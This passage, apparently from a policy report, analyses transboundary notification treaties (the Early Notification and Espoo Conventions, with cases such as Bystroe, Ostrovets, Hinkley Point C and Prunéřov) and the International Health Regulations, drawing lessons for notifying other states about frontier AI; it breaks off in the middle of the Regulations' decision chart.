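The Convention has arguably never been formally invoked, if that requires a state to expressly declare an accident under Articles 1 and 2. Under a looser definition, Japan's reports to the IAEA in March 2011 are the clearest example of its use, since a listed facility in Japan was releasing radioactive material. It is more certain that no state has taken another to arbitration or the International Court of Justice for failing to notify under the Convention, despite the ruthenium cloud and Nyonoksa.

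### The case for routine exchange

Defenders of the system argue that it should not be judged by the number of formal notices. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA acknowledge that a number of events have fallen outside the strict scope of the two conventions, and they describe the practical arrangements that developed in response. According to the IAEA (1990), its emergency response system formally began work on 18 January 1989, with a manual that told governments how to send and request information. A centre in Vienna now operates around the clock. It handles advisory messages as well as formal notifications, and covers radiological events whatever their cause, including deliberate attacks.

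The IAEA keeps the channel usable through regular practice. Since 2001 it has regularly brought together the national authorities that send and receive warnings. It also runs exercises. In May 2005, states and international organisations spent two days responding to a simulated disaster at Romania's Cernavoda plant, partly to find faults in how they exchanged information. Officials who take part several times learn whom to call. The centre also accepts messages about events of any size, so a government can report a leak or a power failure early without admitting that it has caused an international emergency.

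This argument works well for accidents that a government is willing to disclose, which are probably the great majority, and Krško and the Ukrainian reports support it. It is much weaker for the kind of case that prompted the treaty. In 2017 the manuals, the contact list and the 24-hour centre were in place, and the IAEA used them to ask who had released the ruthenium, but no government admitted to an accident.

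## How the Espoo Convention works

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE)'s *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), known as the Espoo Convention, deals with projects that still await approval, whereas the Early Notification Convention deals with accidents. Governments adopted it through UNECE in Espoo, Finland, on 25 February 1991, and it entered into force on 10 September 1997. Many European countries already required an environmental impact assessment, a study of a project's likely effects, before they licensed a large plant or road. The Convention extends that study across the border, so that officials and residents of a neighbouring country can read and comment on it before the decision.

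### Which projects count

A project triggers the Convention's duties if it is on the list in Appendix I and is likely to cause a "significant adverse transboundary impact".

The list is specific and often sets numerical thresholds, so a government cannot easily dispute whether its project is on it. It includes nuclear reactors, large dams, oil refineries, large-diameter pipelines, power stations with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more, and pig farms with more than 900 places for sows. A 2004 amendment expanded the list from 17 items to 22, adding major wind farms among others. Eight parties had not ratified that amendment in September 2025, according to UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda for the thirteenth meeting* (2025), so the shorter list still applies to them. Neither version mentions data centres, although a large power station built to supply one could qualify.

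The second part of the trigger leaves much more to judgement. The Convention does not define "significant", and the word "likely" is hard to apply to rare disasters. Under the Convention, unlike the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a government can argue that a severe reactor accident is too improbable to count, as Britain did over Hinkley Point C. The state of origin also makes the first judgement, because Article 3 requires it to notify any party that "it considers" may be affected.

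Two states can agree to treat an unlisted project as if it were on the list. The criteria suggested in Appendix III are the project's size, location and effects. If the states cannot agree, the procedure does not apply to the project.

Article 1 further narrows the scope to effects on the environment, including human health and safety. Economic and social effects count only if they result from a change in the environment. The project must have its "physical origin" in another party's territory or waters, and effects "exclusively of a global nature" do not count. For software, the requirements of an environmental effect and a physical origin raise much the same difficulty as the "physical consequences" test in the 2001 articles.

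### From the first notice to the final decision

The state of origin must notify the affected state as early as possible, and no later than when it informs its own public. The deadline therefore depends on an event the neighbours can see, rather than a fixed number of days. The notice must describe the project and any known effects across the border, explain what kind of decision is pending, and give a reasonable time for a reply. UNECE's *Guidance on notification according to the Espoo Convention* (2009) recommends sending the notice before officials decide what the assessment will study, and sending at least a copy to the affected state's point of contact.

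The affected state must then say whether it wants to take part. If it declines or does not answer in time, the state of origin owes it nothing further under the procedure. Because ministries may need to consult local authorities before they reply, UNECE advises that a state that allows three weeks at home might need to allow six or seven across a border. In one case, Estonia gave people in Finland 30 days to comment on the assessment report and its own public 21 days. The United Kingdom gave five neighbouring countries ten weeks, then another six for additional material.

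If the affected state takes part, it receives the assessment file. Appendix II requires the file to describe the project, the environment it may harm, the expected effects and the measures that would reduce them. Where appropriate, the file must also discuss reasonable alternatives, including not building the project. It must disclose the methods and assumptions used and identify gaps in knowledge. Identifying these gaps is especially useful to the affected state, because its experts can concentrate on them.

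The public in the affected area must have an opportunity to comment equivalent to that of the public in the state of origin. Both governments share responsibility for distributing the assessment documents and getting comments to the authority that will decide. The articles do not cover translation of the documents, so the states must agree on who translates them and who pays.

Once the environmental impact assessment documents are complete, Article 5 requires the two governments to consult "without undue delay". They agree at the start how long the talks will last. They may discuss alternatives, ways to reduce the harm, and monitoring at the state of origin's expense.

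Under Article 6, the state of origin must take "due account" of the assessment, the comments and the consultations in its final decision, and must send the decision and its reasons to the affected state. If important new information about the cross-border effects emerges before work begins, whichever state learns of it must immediately tell the other, and either can ask for talks on whether to revise the decision.

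After a project is approved, Article 7 requires the two states to decide, if either asks, whether to monitor its effects and how thoroughly. If the monitoring gives either state reasonable grounds to conclude that significant harm is occurring, that state must inform the other at once, and the two must consult on how to reduce the harm.

### The affected state can be overruled

At the end of this process, the state of origin can approve the project over the affected state's objections. *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, a short guide from the International Association for Impact Assessment, states that affected parties "have no right of veto". No article requires the affected state's agreement, though some accounts suggest otherwise. For example, Tsybulska (2026), in *Espoo Convention*, describes the treaty's main aim as preventing significant harm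 abroad without prior consultation "and agreement".

The Convention follows the same principle as the *Lake Lanoux* award and adds a detailed procedure. It requires a government to take "due account" of the neighbour's comments but doesn't specify how much weight to give them. A government clearly breaks this rule if it decides before the comments arrive, but it probably complies if it reads and answers them, even if it rejects every one. The affected state still gets several things it might not otherwise get: a technical file, time to challenge it, and written reasons it can use in later diplomacy or litigation.

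### Nord Stream: a procedure that ran its full course

The first Nord Stream pipeline, which carried Russian gas to Germany along the bed of the Baltic Sea until 2022, shows the procedure working on a project that faced serious political opposition. The route crossed the waters of Russia, Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Germany. All five were states of origin, and the company needed a permit from each. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland took part as affected states, but the company did not need permits from them.

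Russia had signed the Convention but was not a party. PortNews reported in November 2006 that Russia would nevertheless act as a party of origin. Russia had a practical reason to cooperate, since state-run Gazprom held 51% of the venture and could not build the pipeline without permits from the other four countries.

Officials from the Baltic states began meeting in April 2006. According to a Danish government note published by the Folketinget, Denmark's parliament, the five states of origin agreed to send their notifications on the same day, 14 November, with comments due by mid-February 2007. The company wrote the document describing the project and, according to the note, remained responsible for its content, although the five governments commented on drafts.

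The early start gave officials a chance to influence what the company would study. In Finland, the Uusimaa Regional Environment Centre issued its opinion on the assessment programme on 27 February 2007, two years before the full cross-border report appeared (*Statement on Environmental Impact Assessment Programme*, 2007). In March, the five states agreed that a single report should cover the whole pipeline (Nord Stream, 2007). Five separate national reports could have made the combined effect on the Baltic hard to see.

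The company delivered that report in March 2009, in English and the nine languages of the Baltic Sea states. By October it had taken part in 16 rounds of consultation, according to Nord Stream (2009). It had received the last permits by February 2010, about three years and three months after the formal notice, and construction began in April. Nord Stream's *A Pipeline through the Waters of Many Nations* describes a monitoring programme that was to run from the start of construction through 2016.

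It is harder to tell how much the consultations changed the pipeline. Nord Stream attributes its choice of route to 40,000 kilometres of seabed surveys, which helped it avoid sensitive habitats, cultural heritage and munitions wherever possible. But a careful builder would have wanted to avoid old munitions even without the consultations. The clearest change in design came in 2008, when the company dropped a service platform it had planned off the Swedish island of Gotland. The platform had caused alarm in Sweden, but Sweden could also withhold a permit, so its influence did not depend on the Convention alone.

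In its account, the company mentions no comparable concession to Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania or Poland, although it would have had good reason to publicize one to show that it had listened. Finland had asked for a study of a route farther south, but in 2007 the Estonian government gave up one possible means of influence by refusing to let the company survey the seabed in Estonian waters.

Some of the strongest objections to Nord Stream were strategic, because the pipeline let Russia send gas to Germany without going through Poland or Ukraine. Tsybulska notes that there is no record of contact with Ukraine over the project and takes this as evidence that Russia applied the Convention selectively. But Ukraine stood to lose transit revenue and political leverage, which are not environmental effects on its territory, so even a full party to the Convention would probably not have had to notify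 it.

### Use and membership

Most procedures attract far less attention, including one that Ukraine and Poland carried out during Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine. In 2024 Ukraine notified its neighbours of its plan to complete two reactors at the Khmelnitskyi nuclear plant. According to Tsybulska, Polish experts put their questions to the Ukrainian side at a virtual meeting on 14 January 2026, after which the two countries considered the consultations finished.

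UNECE reported in 2009 that countries had applied the Convention steadily more often since 1997. The exact number of times is less certain because it depends on governments' own reports. The parties complete a questionnaire for each three-year period, which UNECE's secretariat uses to review how they apply the treaty. The eighth review covers 2022 to 2024. UNECE's 2025 agenda records that the Implementation Committee, the treaty's compliance body, acknowledged continuing problems with the quality and completeness of the answers. Counts based on these answers are therefore rough, and they cannot show how many projects should have gone through the procedure but did not.

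*Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 45 parties, including the European Union, and shows no withdrawals. Iceland, Russia and the United States signed the Convention in 1991 but have never ratified it. Canada joined with a reservation that excludes projects outside the federal government's powers over environmental assessment. Eight European countries objected, mostly arguing that the reservation made it unclear how much of the Convention Canada had accepted.

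China is outside the UNECE region and cannot yet join. A 2001 amendment would let any UN member apply, but only after every state that was a party on 27 February 2001 has ratified it. In June 2026, the European Union was still urging the last two, Armenia and the United Kingdom, to ratify. The Convention therefore binds neither the United States nor China, the two countries with the leading frontier AI developers.

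### When the affected state hears nothing

If a state learns of a listed project that nobody has told it about, Article 3.7 lets it demand enough information to discuss whether significant harm is likely. If the two governments disagree, either can take the question to an inquiry commission without the other's consent. The Early Notification Convention has no similar provision.

Each side appoints one expert to the commission, and those two choose a president who is neither a national nor a resident of either country. A government cannot block the inquiry by refusing to cooperate. If it appoints no expert, the head of UNECE eventually appoints one, and if it does not take part, the commission can finish without it. The commission must give its opinion within two months of being set up, or four if it needs more time. But the whole process could take about ten months if one side uses all the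 time allowed for appointments, and no article requires construction to stop in the meantime.

The opinion on whether significant cross-border harm is likely is only advisory, although a government would find it awkward to ignore. Romania used this procedure against Ukraine's Bystroe canal in the Danube Delta. As under the 2001 articles, the affected state must first find out about the project on its own. Dredgers and cooling towers are easier to notice than an AI model being trained inside an existing building.

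### The Implementation Committee and the courts

The Implementation Committee, a small body that the parties elect, examines whether states have followed the procedure. A party can bring a complaint against another, and the Committee can open a case itself, often after an environmental group has sent it information. The Convention describes the process as "non-adversarial and assistance-oriented". The Committee can find a breach and recommend a remedy, but cannot impose a fine or cancel a permit.

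The Committee's findings go to the Meeting of the Parties. The United Nations scheduled the Meeting's tenth session for 1–4 December 2026. UNECE's papers from the preceding year list findings on a Ukrainian gold mine and on France's extension of the operating lives of 32 nuclear reactors. The French case shows that the Committee examines even major decisions by powerful states.

The dispute over the Buk Bijela dam, planned on the river Drina in Bosnia and Herzegovina, shows the limits of the Committee's power. Montenegro complained in 2020 that it had not been properly consulted. According to Tsybulska, the Committee found that Bosnia and Herzegovina had failed to notify Montenegro, and recommended a full assessment and a review of the final decision. In Tsybulska's judgement, the case led to procedural steps and recommendations but no real resolution.

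Courts have only a small role under the treaty itself. Article 15 allows disputes to go to the International Court of Justice or arbitration, but neither is compulsory unless both states have declared in advance that they accept it. Verdragenbank records such declarations from only Austria, Bulgaria, Liechtenstein and the Netherlands.

### Commercial and security secrets

Article 2.8 lets each party apply its own laws protecting information whose release would harm "industrial and commercial secrecy or national security". Unlike the similar exception in the 2001 articles, it does not require the state of origin to share as much information as it can. It also has no special procedure for checking whether a claim of secrecy is genuine.

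A recent dispute concerns whether the exception can cover entire projects. In 2025 the Implementation Committee issued findings on whether Poland had complied with the convention when building a border barrier in the Białowieża Forest, a World Heritage site that extends into Belarus. In the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026), the EU and its member states responded by defending Poland's wider border-defence programme, East Shield, and maintained that "such projects are covered by Article 2(8)".

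The wording of Article 2.8 gives this position little support, because it protects "information" and does not mention projects. A government could withhold where the sensors along a fence are and still tell its neighbour about its plan to build the fence and the effects on the forest. If the European Union's reading prevails, a state could avoid the whole procedure by presenting a project as defence-related. Governments that regard frontier AI as a strategic asset would find this option particularly attractive.

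## The Espoo Convention in dispute: four cases

The Convention is tested most when a government badly wants a project that somebody abroad strongly opposes. This happened in four disputes, over a shipping canal in the Danube Delta, nuclear plants in Belarus and England, and a Czech coal plant to which a Pacific island state objected. A later dispute over French reactors reopened the main question of the English case and was due before the Convention's parties in December 2026.

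### Bystroe: the dredger came back

In 2004 Ukraine began dredging a deep-water shipping route between the Danube and the Black Sea, along the Bystroe branch of the delta. Romania, which shares the delta, complained that Ukraine had ignored the Convention, and that year it requested an inquiry commission, the first in the treaty's history. Ukraine replied, according to an account on the New Zealand news site Scoop, that the Convention did not apply because the work was on Ukrainian territory, an argument that would exempt every project the Convention covers.

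The commission reported in July 2006, about two years after Romania's request and well beyond the Convention's timetable. Its Romanian, Ukrainian and independent experts all agreed that the canal was likely to cause significant harm across the border. They expected the dredging to destroy floodplain habitats where fish spawn and birds nest, and to raise sediment levels downstream. They also expected dumping the spoil in the Black Sea to cloud the water. The commission's chair, Joost Terwindt, later presented the findings to a working group of governments. UNECE (2007) lists a representative of Nord Stream, whose pipeline was then entering the same procedure, among those present.

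A Ukrainian expert had backed the finding, so Ukraine could hardly dispute the facts, but it went on dredging. *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006), from the ICPDR, the international commission that protects the Danube, reports that the dredger *Tsuryupinsk* returned on 4 November 2006 to clear stretches that had silted up since 2004. The inquiry had concluded that work should stop until the ecological consequences had been properly evaluated. The ICPDR's *Finding a common ground for international cooperation* (2008) reports that talks had stalled by the start of 2008 and Ukraine was continuing with the project, though it then became more willing to negotiate.

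In May 2008 the parties met in Bucharest and decided that Ukraine had broken the Convention. They also warned it not to continue the works, as the Romanian news agency Mediafax reported. Romania had waited about four years for this formal decision, and it waited much longer for Ukraine to follow the procedure. The two countries signed an agreement on how to apply the Convention to each other's projects only in November 2022. According to the Ukrainian environmental law group EPL, the agreement has detailed rules on notification, access to documents, public information, monitoring and a joint commission on impact assessment.

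By then Russia's invasion had made Ukraine's Danube ports an important outlet for its grain. Early in 2023 Romania protested that Ukraine was deepening the canal again. In May 2023 Ukraine sent Romania an environmental assessment of a plan to reconstruct the route, and Romania consulted its public. UNECE's *Report of the Implementation Committee on its fifty-seventh session* (2023) gives credit for the 2022 agreement and takes the war into account, but concludes that Ukraine was still in breach, 19 years after Romania first asked for an inquiry.

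The inquiry did influence the technical work. Consultants assessing the canal's reconstruction for Ukraine used the 2006 findings to decide which cross-border effects mattered most, and added a study of the effects on sturgeon. Romania eventually got a serious examination of the harm it had complained about, but by then Ukraine had been using and dredging the channel for years.

### Ostrovets: four rulings and a finished power station

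Belarus built its first nuclear power plant at Ostrovets, near the border with Lithuania and about 50 kilometres from the Lithuanian capital, Vilnius. Lithuania complained to the Convention's Implementation Committee in 2011. NucNet's *Belarus nuclear plant in non compliance with Espoo Convention* describes an April 2013 report that found Belarus had approved the site without following the Convention. According to the report, Belarus had not formally consulted Lithuania, explained its choice of site, or taken due account of Lithuania's comments. Belarus had already signed a construction deal with Russia in July 2012.

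In 2014 the parties declared that Belarus had violated four articles. They also asked it to seek an independent assessment of the site from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In January 2017 an agency team examined the plant's protection against earthquakes and other external hazards, but Lithuania objected that the review left out how Belarus had chosen the site.

The parties were due to take up that narrower question at a meeting in Minsk, Belarus, in June 2017, but the meeting ended without a decision on Ostrovets or any other compliance case, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ostrovets in the focus of the Meeting of the Espoo Convention Parties*. The matter had to wait for a special session in Geneva in February 2019. In *Non-compliance case concerning the Ostrovets nuclear power plant*, the Lithuanian delegation asked other EU governments to prepare for that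 session.

On 7 February 2019 the parties to the Convention ruled against Belarus. Its assessment had mentioned other possible sites and the criteria for choosing among them, but the parties found that it "does not provide sufficient information to support and justify the choice" (quoted in Charter97's *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP*). The Belarusian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) replied the same day that the Convention contains no test of sufficiency and that the Committee had never explained which information was missing.

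Belarus was partly right. The Convention asks for a description of reasonable alternatives "where appropriate" but doesn't say how detailed it must be, and a government can't easily correct an omission that nobody has pointed out. But a list of rejected sites without adequate reasons for rejecting them gives the neighbour very little to discuss, and Lithuania mainly wanted to discuss the location because the plant was so close to its capital.

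The first reactor began supplying electricity on 3 November 2020. On 11 December, the parties confirmed the breach again at a session Lithuania organised, according to the Lithuanian foreign ministry's *Parties to the Espoo Convention reaffirmed that Belarus had failed to comply*. The second reactor followed in 2023. That December, the parties unanimously found Belarus in breach again and noted that it had made too little progress on the Committee's recommendations, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of the Environment's *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (2023).

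None of these decisions moved the plant or noticeably delayed it, but they were of some use to Lithuania. The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity* quotes a reaction calling the 2019 ruling "hard proof" that Belarus had broken international law and that Lithuania was right to refuse the plant's electricity. Lithuania had already passed its law against buying that electricity in 2017, so the ruling gave it a justification for an existing policy.

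Belarus has stayed in the Convention. In April 2023 it used the same procedure to complain about Poland's barrier in the Białowieża Forest. UNECE records that the Committee asked Poland to specify in detail its security reasons for not notifying Belarus. Belarus evidently still thought the procedure was worth using, though it had ignored rulings against itself for nearly a decade.

### Hinkley Point C: when is an accident "likely"?

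In March 2013 the British government gave planning consent for two reactors at Hinkley Point, on the Somerset coast. It had concluded that the plant was unlikely to have significant effects in other countries, so it notified none. No government brought a formal complaint, but an Irish environmental group and a German member of parliament wrote to the Implementation Committee. The committee took up the case on its own initiative and found in 2016 that Britain had broken the Convention.

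Everybody agreed that nuclear plants were on the Convention's list of hazardous projects and that Hinkley Point would do little harm abroad in normal operation. They disagreed about how the word "likely" applied to accidents.

Environment Agency Austria's *Hinkley Point C* accepts that the calculated probability of a severe accident with a large release was below one in ten million a year, but maintains that such an accident could not be ruled out. It defines a large release as more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a long-lived radioactive substance. Chernobyl released roughly 85,000 terabecquerels. If that upper limit on the probability applies to each of the two reactors, and both run for 60 years, the chance of such a release over the plant's lifetime is at most about 1 in 80,000.

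In ordinary English an event with those odds is not likely. Britain also argued that its nuclear regulators would not license an unsafe plant, so the planning authorities could assume competent supervision when they judged the risk. The Court of Appeal in London accepted this approach in 2014, when it rejected a challenge by An Taisce, the Irish heritage trust. The problem is that the state of origin then relies on its own regulators to establish that its neighbours have nothing to be consulted about. Austria's experts wanted to question the calculation itself. They thought the developers had not sufficiently shown that large early releases were practically eliminated, and that the proposed reactor design did not yet guarantee that the containment would survive a severe accident.

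The Committee began from the opposite presumption. In a 2008 opinion from the Bystroe dispute, it had said that "notification is necessary unless a significant adverse transboundary impact can be excluded". It reads the word "likely" in the light of the precautionary principle, so a government has to rule out such harm before it may decide not to notify. In 2023 the Committee applied this demanding test to a planned tourist resort in Ukraine's Svydovets mountains, 78 kilometres from the nearest border, and considered significant cross-border harm possible because a river connected the site to the border.

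The compliance committee of the Aarhus Convention, which gives the public rights to environmental information and participation, came to a similar view of Hinkley Point. It criticised Britain for failing to inform people abroad about the plant. According to The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*, the committee said authorities must weigh how bad an accident would be "even if the risk of an accident is very small". The British government replied that it had consulted extensively and remained confident that no other country's environment would suffer significantly.

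The strongest argument for the committees' reading is that notification is a light burden. The state of origin has to send documents and answer questions, but it keeps the right to build. If a needless notice means a few months of correspondence and a missing one means that a neighbour never examines a possible catastrophe, a low threshold makes sense. The argument against it is that hardly any large hazardous project can meet a standard of exclusion. Taken literally, the rule would require a government to notify distant countries about every refinery and dam, and officials would soon treat the notices as routine mail.

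The parties did not choose between the two readings. At Minsk in 2017 they failed to endorse the Committee's findings on Britain, which were in the same draft decision on compliance as the other cases. BEIS's *Espoo Implemenation Committee Recommendations* (2017), a letter the British business and energy ministry sent to Germany six weeks later, sets out the compromise. Britain still denied any breach, but offered current environmental information on the plant and gave Germany 12 weeks to comment. It promised to publish a summary of the responses and answer any substantial issues. If scientific evidence revealed likely significant effects abroad, it would look at how its regulators might deal with them.

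Germany thus got its first opportunity to comment through this process more than four years after the planning decision, with no prospect of reopening it. EDF, the French company behind the project, had already committed to building the plant, which was still under construction in 2026. More usefully, Britain undertook to tell Germany about any future application for a material change at Hinkley Point, even if it expected no significant effect abroad. British planners had also written to Germany about another proposed nuclear plant, Wylfa Newydd in Wales, before the developer applied for consent.

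### The French reactors

The same argument soon spread from new reactors to old ones. Much of Europe's nuclear fleet dates from the 1970s and 1980s, and governments have been letting reactors run longer than their designers planned. Extending a reactor's life involves little visible construction, so it was unclear whether an extension counts as a new project under the Convention. In 2020 the parties endorsed guidance under which many life extensions need a cross-border assessment.

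France has the largest fleet of nuclear reactors in Europe. On 29 June 2023 its nuclear regulator decided, without any cross-border assessment, that Tricastin 1, one of four reactors at a plant on the Rhône, could continue operating. Greenpeace France had already been writing to the Implementation Committee about France's plans for 32 reactors. The Committee examined Tricastin 1 against the guidance. In November 2025 it found France in breach, according to *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025) by Joint Project, a network of European groups critical of nuclear power.

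The finding needed confirmation at the parties' meeting in December 2026. In a statement of 23 November, reproduced in nuclear-news' *Espoo Convention under pressure* (2026), environmental groups from Germany, Switzerland and Luxembourg said that France intended to block it and that the Committee had identified 13 other French extensions that broke the rules. These groups want the reactors closed, so they are not neutral, but a French attempt to block the finding is plausible because the Committee's findings on Britain had failed at the same stage. *Französisches AKW Tricastin-1* (Janzing, 2026) reports the groups' concern that the case would set a precedent.

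France had meanwhile begun to change its practice. Joint Project's *France conducts EIA for lifetime extension of 900 MW reactor fleet* (2026) reports that by June 2026 France had put six older reactors, including Tricastin 3 and 4, through an environmental impact assessment. Environment Agency Austria's *Tricastin 3&4 LTO* (2026) confirms that France gave notice of its safety review of those two reactors, which started up in 1980 and 1981. Austrian experts could therefore study both through a procedure that France had not used for the neighbouring reactor.

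Joint Project's main complaint is that the French documents included no alternatives, such as other ways to generate the electricity, and no long-term forecast of how much France would need. The omission resembles the one at Ostrovets. A government may be willing to discuss how to make a reactor safer but not whether it needs the reactor.

The Netherlands put up less resistance to consulting other countries. In 2012, while preparing to extend the life of its Borssele plant to the end of 2033, it informed the neighbouring Belgian region of Flanders but not the national authorities of Belgium or Germany. The Committee examined the case and closed it in 2023 without finding a breach. For the next extension, beyond 2033, the Dutch government consulted ten countries while it was still deciding what the assessment should study.

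### Prunéřov: a coal plant and a Pacific state

In December 2009 the Federated States of Micronesia, an island country in the western Pacific, asked the Czech government to let it take part in the assessment of a plan by the energy company ČEZ to rebuild Prunéřov II, a large power station that burns lignite, an especially polluting coal. Micronesia argued that the plant's greenhouse gases would contribute to the climate change that threatened its islands. A news report reprinted by Mines and Communities (2010) put Prunéřov's carbon dioxide emissions at about 40 times Micronesia's.

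Micronesia was not a party to the Espoo Convention, which excludes effects that are exclusively global. The request relied on Czech law instead. Lopes (2010) explains in *FSM vs. Czech* that the European Union's impact assessment rules gave rights to "another Member State", but the Czech act implementing those rules and the Convention defined an affected state as any whose territory a project's significant environmental impacts could reach. Greenpeace argued that this definition had no geographical limit.

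ČEZ called the plant's effect on the climate "entirely marginal and unprovable". In one sense this was hard to dispute, since nobody could trace a centimetre of sea-level rise in Micronesia to one Czech plant. But the owner of every power station could say the same, and if they are all right, nobody is answerable for the harm they cause together.

Micronesia also made a more technical objection, which was more effective. ČEZ described the project as a retrofit, for which European guidance allowed an efficiency of 38%. The guidance required 42–45% for a new lignite plant. But ČEZ had announced in press releases in 2005 that it would "completely rebuild" the station. On 26 January 2010 the Czech environment minister, Jan Dusík, announced that the government would treat the plant as new and commission an independent international review of its technology, but he did not respond to the argument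 about the climate.

The review did not stop the project. Greenpeace's *Czech Minister of Environment resigns* reports that Dusík left office rather than approve it. The next minister, Rut Bízková, approved the assessment that April. In a statement published by Scoop, campaigners pointed out that Bízková had once worked for ČEZ and denounced the decision as political manipulation.

Sources differ over whether Micronesia won anything. The Climate Litigation Database classifies its request for an assessment as granted. Frank Bold's *Climate EIA Precedent*, by the lawyers who represented Micronesia, says that the final decision officially rejected Micronesia's concerns. It adds that the Czech authorities did assess the plant's effects on the climate, and required ČEZ to cut carbon dioxide from its other projects by more than five million tonnes over 25 years. The lawyers had reason to present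 the case as a success, so their admission of a formal defeat is credible. The database probably lists the request as granted because an assessment took place.

Prunéřov is still the most surprising of the four cases. Micronesia had no rights under the treaty, no border with the Czech Republic and almost no economic influence over Prague, yet it helped to obtain an outside review and an assessment of climate effects. It had good lawyers, and allies inside the Czech Republic who opposed the plant for their own reasons. Those allies probably deserve at least as much credit as Micronesia for the five million tonnes.

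### Improbable disasters and harms to everyone

Bystroe and Ostrovets were politically hard cases, but they fitted the Convention well because each involved an identifiable project beside a border and a neighbour with an obvious interest. The treaty's central idea, that a government can identify the countries a project is likely to harm, was harder to apply to Hinkley Point and Prunéřov.

At Hinkley Point the harm was improbable but potentially vast. If the duty to notify depends on how likely harm is, it applies more readily to a pig farm that regularly pollutes a shared river than to a reactor that will almost certainly never fail. The text of the 2001 articles avoids this result, but the Espoo Committee could avoid it only by interpreting the convention, and a government can dispute that interpretation.

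Frontier AI would make this problem worse. Reactor engineers have decades of operating records, tested components and an established method for estimating how often a core might melt. Nobody has a comparable method for estimating how likely an AI model is to help someone cause a disaster or to escape its developer's control. A government could avoid giving notice under a "likely" test by choosing a low enough expert estimate, but it would have to give notice of almost every frontier model if the test required it to exclude the harm. A workable rule would need a trigger that officials can check without agreeing on how likely the harm is, such as a model's measured ability to break into computer systems.

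The harm from Prunéřov was close to certain in total but tiny for each country. If Micronesia was an affected state, so was every country with a coastline, and the Czech government would have owed each of them documents, time to comment and consultations. The Espoo procedure can handle the ten countries that the Netherlands consulted over Borssele, but it was not designed for 190 governments with different languages and objections. A state that had to hold separate talks with all of them might never finish. Publishing the documents through an international body would be practical, but it would give each country much less than the dialogue that Romania or Lithuania was owed.

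A widely used AI model can raise both difficulties at once, because its most serious failures are improbable and its users live almost everywhere.

### Does the treaty change projects or only produce paper?

The four cases give little evidence that the Convention changes a project when the government is determined to build it. Ukraine dredged the Bystroe canal, Belarus built its plant where it had planned to, and Britain left its planning consent in place. The largest concession, at Prunéřov, came through Czech law and domestic politics. Much of the reason is that rulings take years and work can continue in the meantime. The parties took about four years to rule on Bystroe and nearly eight on the choice of site at Ostrovets, and the Committee took three years over Hinkley Point. The state of origin therefore gains by carrying on until the plant or canal is too expensive to abandon.

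The treaty does more than produce paper. Governments that had resisted the procedure for one project often followed it more closely for the next. Britain wrote to Germany about Wylfa, the Netherlands widened its consultation on Borssele, France put six reactors through an assessment, and Ukraine sent Romania its file on the canal. The Convention doesn't explain all of this, since EU law imposes similar duties on France and the Netherlands, and Ukraine needed Romania's cooperation during the war. But the Committee had examined all four governments before they changed their behavior, and that probably made some difference.

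A safer reactor matters more than a better procedure, but the cases do not show how often a foreign expert's question led a developer to change a design. The best evidence on this would come from uncontested procedures, which few people study.

Defenders of the Convention also argue that disputes are the exception. The guide by the International Association for Impact Assessment says the treaty has been effective in getting governments to talk about planned projects and has helped reduce tensions across borders. It gives no figures, but the Committee's case numbers roughly indicate how common disputes are. By September 2023 they had reached 9 for complaints by states, 11 for cases the Committee opened itself, and 37 for inquiries based on information from others. Some disputes appear in more than one series, so the total is a few dozen in about two decades, among 45 parties. The defenders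 are therefore probably right that most procedures pass without a formal dispute.

The figure makes the treaty look better than it is, because a dispute arises only if someone abroad finds out about a project and has the patience to pursue it. The disputes are also concentrated on the projects that matter most. Of the cases before the Committee in September 2023, those about nuclear power involved Belarus, Ukraine, the Netherlands and France. A treaty that works smoothly for roads and wind farms is useful, but Lithuania joined expecting it to work that way for a reactor too.

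Governments' support for the compliance system also depends on whose project is being examined. In June 2026 Belarus asked that the treaty's official review of implementation mention difficulties caused by unclear provisions. According to the Council of the European Union, the EU and its member states proposed softer wording because they feared the Belarusian text could be used as an excuse for inadequate implementation. They defended East Shield in the same set of statements.

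## Notifying every state at once: the International Health Regulations

The Espoo Convention assumes that a government can identify the few countries its project may harm. That assumption fails for infectious disease, because a virus can reach any country with an airport, and it would also fail for a widely used AI model. Under the International Health Regulations, the state of origin sends one notice to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, which decides what to pass on. The state does not have to work out who is at risk. WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) reports 196 parties, more than four times as many as the Espoo Convention has.

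### SARS and the end of the short list

The first Regulations, from 1969, covered six diseases. Governments later cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a release from PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. In 1995 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's members, called for a thorough revision. Work on it went slowly until a new disease made it urgent.

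People in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong began falling ill with severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until 11 February 2003. Ten days later a doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel and infected other guests, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. More than 8,000 people caught SARS and 774 died. China broke no rule in the Regulations by staying silent, just as the Soviet Union had broken no treaty by staying silent about Chernobyl. SARS was not on the list of three diseases and, because it was new, could not have been on any list of known diseases.

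The Assembly adopted the revised Regulations on 23 May 2005, and they took effect on 15 June 2007 (Bahrain Ministry of Health, *International Health Regulations (2005)*).

### The decision chart

The revised Regulations replaced the list with a one-page chart, Annex 2. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces the chart with the latest changes. States must report even a single case of four diseases: smallpox, polio from a wild-type virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. An official who confirms one case does not have to judge how severe the outbreak is or where it will spread. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) borrows this "always notify" list for AI incidents.

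The state must always work through four questions for a second group of diseases, which includes cholera, yellow fever and Ebola. It must do the same for any other event of potential international concern, even if the cause is unknown.

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
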